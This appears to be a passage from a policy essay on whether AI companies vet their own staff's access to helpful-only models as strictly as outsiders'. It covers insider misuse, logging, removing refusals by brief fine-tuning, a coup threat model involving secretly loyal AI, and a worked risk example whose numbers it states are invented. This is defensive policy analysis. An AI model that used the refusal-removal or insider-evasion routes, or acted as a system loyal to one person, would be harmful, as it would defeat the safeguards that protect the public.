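A developer can monitor its own engineer more easily than an outsider, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because both send their requests to the developer's servers. The company can log the outsider's requests as easily as the engineer's, unless it has agreed not to, as some companies have for outside evaluators. It also can't see what the engineer does at home with an answer he has memorized. In cybersecurity, the engineer may be the more dangerous of the two, since he needs only a computer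 to use what he learns.

A developer worried that it can't see what outsiders do with a model can require logs, or ask a university to vouch for the people in its laboratory. That worry is a reason to check outsiders more closely, but it doesn't show that the company can stop checking staff. Being able to see an engineer's requests helps the company only if someone looks at them.

### The cost of delay

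People who build and test safeguards need models without them, sometimes every day. An engineer who trains a biology classifier may need thousands of examples of harmful answers, and requiring a form for each question would be absurd. Time can also be short. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7. An engineer who waited two weeks for approval would have lost a third of that time, and the public might have got a worse classifier as a result.

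The company can approve a person and a project once, with an end date, rather than review each question. It already knows who works on biology classifiers, so it could approve those staff before a new model is ready. Stix and colleagues suggest authorization tokens that expire, which would end access automatically.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research nonprofit, describes a looser arrangement for research that could be either legitimate or harmful. By default, the company would allow the research, log it, and later compare it with the person's official duties. Questions about influenza would pass if they came from someone who builds biology classifiers but would need explaining if they came from someone in billing. Projects that used a lot of computing power would need approval from more people. Reviewing the work afterwards saves time, but by then the person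 already has the answer, so this approach probably suits ordinary coding better than questions about weapons.

A more radical reply is that companies may not need to keep helpful-only models at all. In *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one commenter thought companies could plausibly train models that are useful internally without being helpful-only. They could then make a compliant version for each evaluation and delete its weights afterwards. This might not take much work, since OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with only a short stage of extra training. Nobody seems to have tested the idea publicly, and it would suit occasional evaluations better than year-round classifier work.

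The argument from delay also applies only to people who do this work, since someone in sales who dislikes refusals loses very little by waiting. Stix and colleagues propose full access for selected, security-cleared staff, such as security researchers, and limited or no access for others, such as product and sales teams.

Delay can harm outsiders too. Hugging Face's security team had no exemption when AI models attacked the company, so it had to analyze the attack with a different model. If urgency justifies quick approval for staff, it justifies it for a defender under attack too.

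### Staff who can already reach the weights

If the engineer can copy a model's weights or retrain it, he could remove the refusals himself and run the result without a classifier. Requiring him to apply for the helpful-only version would then not stop him from using a model without those safeguards.

This is true of some staff, but probably not of most. Delaney and colleagues distinguish between people who can send requests to a model, people who can fine-tune it (train it further) and people who can access its weights. They want companies to report roughly how many people are in each group. Only the last two groups can get around a restriction on the model's answers in this way.

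The routes also differ in difficulty. Someone stealing Anthropic's weights would have to get past the two-person rule and find powerful hardware to run them, while asking a helpful-only model a question takes a minute. An application process would therefore mainly stop people who are impulsive or less skilled. It wouldn't stop the most capable insiders, but current security may not stop them either. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that stopping them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

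Fine-tuning is harder to deal with. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model without guardrails, and that technical staff fine-tune models often. Stix and colleagues want companies to make sure that no employee can run large fine-tuning jobs unmonitored, but a small job may be enough to remove refusals. A company that restricts helpful-only models would therefore have to monitor small jobs too. This would be more work, but it seems better than dropping the restriction because some people could evade it.

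### The same answer does the same harm

The simplest argument for one standard is that if the engineer and the virologist each get a working method for making a dangerous virus, the people who might catch it have no reason to care who employs them. This is hard to dispute as far as it goes, and OpenAI seems to accept it in principle. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external". But the framework's table of safeguards for High-capability models requires protection against misuse only before external deployment.

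But risk also depends on how likely each person is to misuse the answer, and on whether anyone would stop them. If the engineer is less likely to do harm, or more likely to be caught, fewer checks on him could leave the same risk as the full list does for an outsider. So the argument supports requiring equal assurance from insiders and outsiders better than it supports requiring identical checks.

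Delaney and colleagues' test comes close to equivalent assurance. They ask a company to argue that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than people could already create with publicly available AI systems and other tools. A company could apply the same test to its exempt customers.

One drawback of measuring risk against public models is that a company could relax its checks every time those models improved. If someone releases a strong open-weight model next year, the engineer's access will add less risk by comparison, even though he can do exactly what he could before.

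### Stronger models and wider permissions

Staff can often use models that no customer has. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm*, a November Axios article, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her sources are more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of them think companies should stop training new models, so they may not be typical. Still, both companies have disclosed models they used internally and didn't release.

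According to Mills, people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, ordinary customers would have no exemption to apply for, and access to the most dangerous models would depend almost entirely on the rules for staff. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson was talking about safety in general, but the remark also applies to staff misuse.

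Staff may also be able to do more with the same model. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who can write the system prompt and could instruct the model to always act in his interest. They also describe a less visible route, in which a company builds an internal tool on a helpful-only model and everyone who uses the tool gets much of what that model can do. Someone in accounting might then have more dangerous access than the virologist, without having asked for it.

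One argument for treating insiders differently is that someone has to use a new model before anyone knows how dangerous it is. That will usually be the developer's own staff, since an outsider can't sensibly be the first to test it. This justifies early access for a small team, but it doesn't explain why the whole company should have the model soon afterwards. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies evaluate a model before opening it to staff, and give fewer people access as models become more capable.

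### A company judging its own people

A reviewer who turns down the engineer delays the company's own project and hears complaints from his manager, whereas turning down the virologist mostly hurts her. Even an honest reviewer may therefore find it easier to approve the engineer.

Stix and colleagues identify two other pressures toward leniency with insiders. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so people who want the work done have a reason to weaken them internally. Companies also have less to gain from making internal models safe, because their reputation with customers depends on the products customers see. Anthropic's review of old transcripts may be an example of this leniency, since the company hasn't reported reading any of the flagged transcripts from its own teams.

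Companies have strong reason to guard against theft by their own staff, because an employee who sold the weights to a competitor or a foreign government could ruin the business. They have a weaker reason to worry about an employee who quietly uses a model to harm strangers, although a public scandal would hurt them badly. This may be part of why companies publish more about protecting weights than about who can use helpful-only models.

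Stix and colleagues would not let the people who want the work done decide on access. They propose an internal team to test models and enforce the limits on access, and a separate board to decide whether staff may use a model, who may use it and for what. They prefer a board of outside experts because it would have fewer conflicts of interest. The board could review patterns of use daily and audit everyone's permissions, especially after a near miss. If national security were at stake, officials could take the board's place and require clearances.

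An outside board may not work if the company can overrule or disband it. An evaluator such as METR, whose remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices, could do a simpler check by comparing a sample of staff approvals with a sample of customer approvals. The evaluator wouldn't need the power to refuse anyone access.

### Checking results without the model

Outside researchers can't fully check a result if they can't use the model that produced it. Anthropic, for example, has judged how harmful an answer is by comparing it with a helpful-only model's answer. A university researcher who thought this comparison made the classifiers look too good would need the helpful-only answers to check that, but Anthropic has good reason not to share them.

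Sharing the model with everyone who doubts a result would spread the knowledge that the classifiers are meant to block. A few trusted evaluators can check the result instead, and academics can test the same method on an open-weight model whose refusals they have removed. The academics would learn whether the method works in general, but not whether Anthropic's number was right.

This argument is about how much access outsiders get, and a company could answer it by giving more evaluators the access its own researchers have, without changing how it vets the engineer. But a company that considers every unaffiliated academic too risky to be given a model, and then asks the public to trust its own staff's results from that model, should at least explain how it decided that the staff were safe.

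### Leaders, and the danger of too few people having access

Most of the arguments so far are for giving fewer people access. Forethought, however, worries that a very small group could end up with sole access to the most powerful AI and use it to seize control of a country.

Forethought's reasoning starts from AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy. Companies would probably keep those abilities from the public, and might restrict their own employees too. But the restrictions might not bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access, arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce legal liability. A head of state could demand it on grounds of national security. Once AI systems did most of the research, few employees would need access, so few could notice what a leader was doing. Forethought also describes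 AI systems that obey only one person, and systems that are secretly loyal to one person.

Executives are a bigger worry here than a junior engineer with six weeks of access. The engineer can't order a thousand copies of the model to work for him, and somebody else controls the log of what he does. An executive might be able to order the copies and control the log, and might also employ the person who reviews it. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against the most senior people in the company. It would prefer that companies not train unrestricted models at all. If they do, it wants the models to run only through interfaces that record their use, or to require permission from several people. Anthropic similarly recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that would restrict everyone, including the chief executive.

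Forethought also recommends a form of parity that gives some outsiders more access. If a capability isn't safe to make public but would help one person gain power, Forethought recommends sharing it with independent people such as auditors, regulators and members of different political parties. For general abilities like strategy, it says these people should get the same access as the company's executives. If they can't have access, they should at least be able to monitor how insiders use the capability.

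There are good objections to this argument. Forethought says the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when it published its report, so the argument has less force for a model that only helps with virology. A leader determined to seize power could also remove the rules. Forethought accepts this, but expects well-established rules to be harder to remove, particularly if they impose little burden and many people understand why they exist. Giving more people access also increases the chance that someone will misuse it.

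Stix and colleagues describe the same tension within a company. Limiting access to selected teams reduces the risk of unchecked use, but it can mean that fewer people know what the system can do or what others use it for. If only leaders have access and everyone is bound by strict confidentiality, there may be almost no oversight.

A milder version of the problem already exists. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Forethought's ideas to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. When a company restricts a model like Mythos for safety, a few private individuals decide who can use it to prepare for attacks. Even if nobody is planning a coup, this matters to a hospital that wants to find the weaknesses in its network before an attacker does.

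A company can guard against both dangers by limiting how many people use a model without safeguards, while letting many more know that the model exists, see who is using it and read the logs. The chief executive's request for access would need a written reason and an end date, just like an engineer's.

### A worked example with invented numbers

How much the checks on staff and outsiders can differ while still giving equivalent assurance depends on numbers that nobody has published. A simple example, using only invented numbers, shows which quantities matter.

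A developer gives 500 outsiders and 3,000 staff access to a model without misuse safeguards. It wants to estimate how many people in each group will misuse the model without anyone finding out:

expected undetected misusers = people × chance of ill intent × share undetected

Suppose one outsider in 10,000 has ill intent, compared with one employee in 20,000, because hiring screens out some bad people. Suppose also that the company would miss half of the misuse by outsiders but only a tenth of that by staff, because it reviews staff logs closely.

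| Group | People | Chance of ill intent | Share undetected | Expected undetected misusers | Risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.025 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Staff, logging works | 3,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 0.015 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Staff, logging fails | 3,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 100% | 0.15 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Fewer staff, logging fails | 500 | 1 in 20,000 | 100% | 0.025 | 1 in 20,000 |

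As long as logging works, the 3,000 staff together pose less risk than the 500 outsiders. The company could then fairly claim equivalent assurance without requiring the engineer to fill in the same form as the virologist.

If logging fails, the risk from staff rises tenfold, to six times the risk from outsiders. Such a failure can go unnoticed, as it did when Anthropic's contractors worked for eleven months without biological classifiers. If the same failure also hid all outsider activity, the outsider figure would only double, to 0.05. The staff figure depends much more on the logs because the company relied on them instead of other checks. The company could miss about 17% of staff misuse before staff became a bigger risk than outsiders, so it would need to know how good its monitoring was. One way to find out would be to test the monitors with simulated misuse by employees.

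Per person, however, an employee is no riskier than an outsider, even when logging fails completely. A company could therefore claim to hold each person to the same standard while its staff as a group were six times as dangerous. The risk per person is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular engineer, but the total risk should determine how many engineers have access.

The last row shows that if the company limited the exemption to 500 staff, the total risk from staff would be no higher than the risk from outsiders, even with no monitoring. The company would still have to be right about the chance of ill intent.

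The example covers only people who mean harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that official US definitions of insider risk also include people who cause harm through carelessness or mistakes. An engineer who fell for a phishing email might give an attacker access to his exempt account.

Suppose, again with an invented number, that one person in 1,000 in either group would let this happen, and that the company would miss it as often as it misses deliberate misuse. That would add 0.25 to the outsiders' figure, bringing it to 0.275, and 0.3 to the staff's, bringing it to 0.315 with logging working. The staff would then be the bigger risk, and careful hiring would have made almost no difference. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report whether they train staff to recognize phishing and coercion. Such training could reduce this part of the risk.

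The example also leaves out severity. If employees had a stronger model, each case of misuse could do more damage. Harm only about 1.7 times as bad would cancel the staff's advantage in the original figures. With biological weapons the difference could be far larger, or zero if the older model was already good enough.

Log review may detect misuse by staff too late to stop it. A reviewer who reads the log on Friday may find that an engineer got the answer he wanted on Monday. For a question about a pathogen, a company would care about how much misuse it could stop in time, and that share is probably lower than the share it eventually discovers.

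### What the public record shows about staff misuse

The chance that an employee has ill intent matters most in the example and is also the hardest number to estimate. None of the incidents in the earlier sections involves an employee who deliberately used a model without safeguards to hurt people. Stix and colleagues mention a "rogue employee" only as an example of a threat outside their scope, and Delaney and colleagues discuss hypothetical actions by insiders. Court records or press reports may still contain such a case.

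Neither of the nearest incidents was a deliberate breach by a developer's own employee. The contractors who got an API key to Anthropic's models deliberately broke the limits on their access, but they worked for vendors. The deletion of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster was an accident.

The absence of known cases is some evidence that staff misuse isn't common. If one employee in a hundred were using helpful-only models to plan attacks, someone would probably have noticed by now. But the absence of cases is poor evidence about rare misuse, which is the worry with biological weapons. If a company had 3,000 exempt staff, would catch every case and had found none, it could rule out with about 95% confidence only a rate above roughly one in 1,000. That is 20 times the chance of ill intent that the example assumes for staff. If the company would catch only half the cases, it could rule out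 only rates above about one in 500.

Few companies could claim even that much. Outsiders don't know how many staff have exemptions or how much of their use anyone reviews, and a company that caught an employee misusing a model might dismiss them without telling the public. California's incident rules mostly wouldn't require a report unless someone had been harmed.

The lack of cases doesn't favor staff over outsiders either, because the earlier sections also contain no case of an approved customer using an exemption to plan an attack. If a clean record excused the engineer from giving a reason for his access, it would excuse the virologist too.
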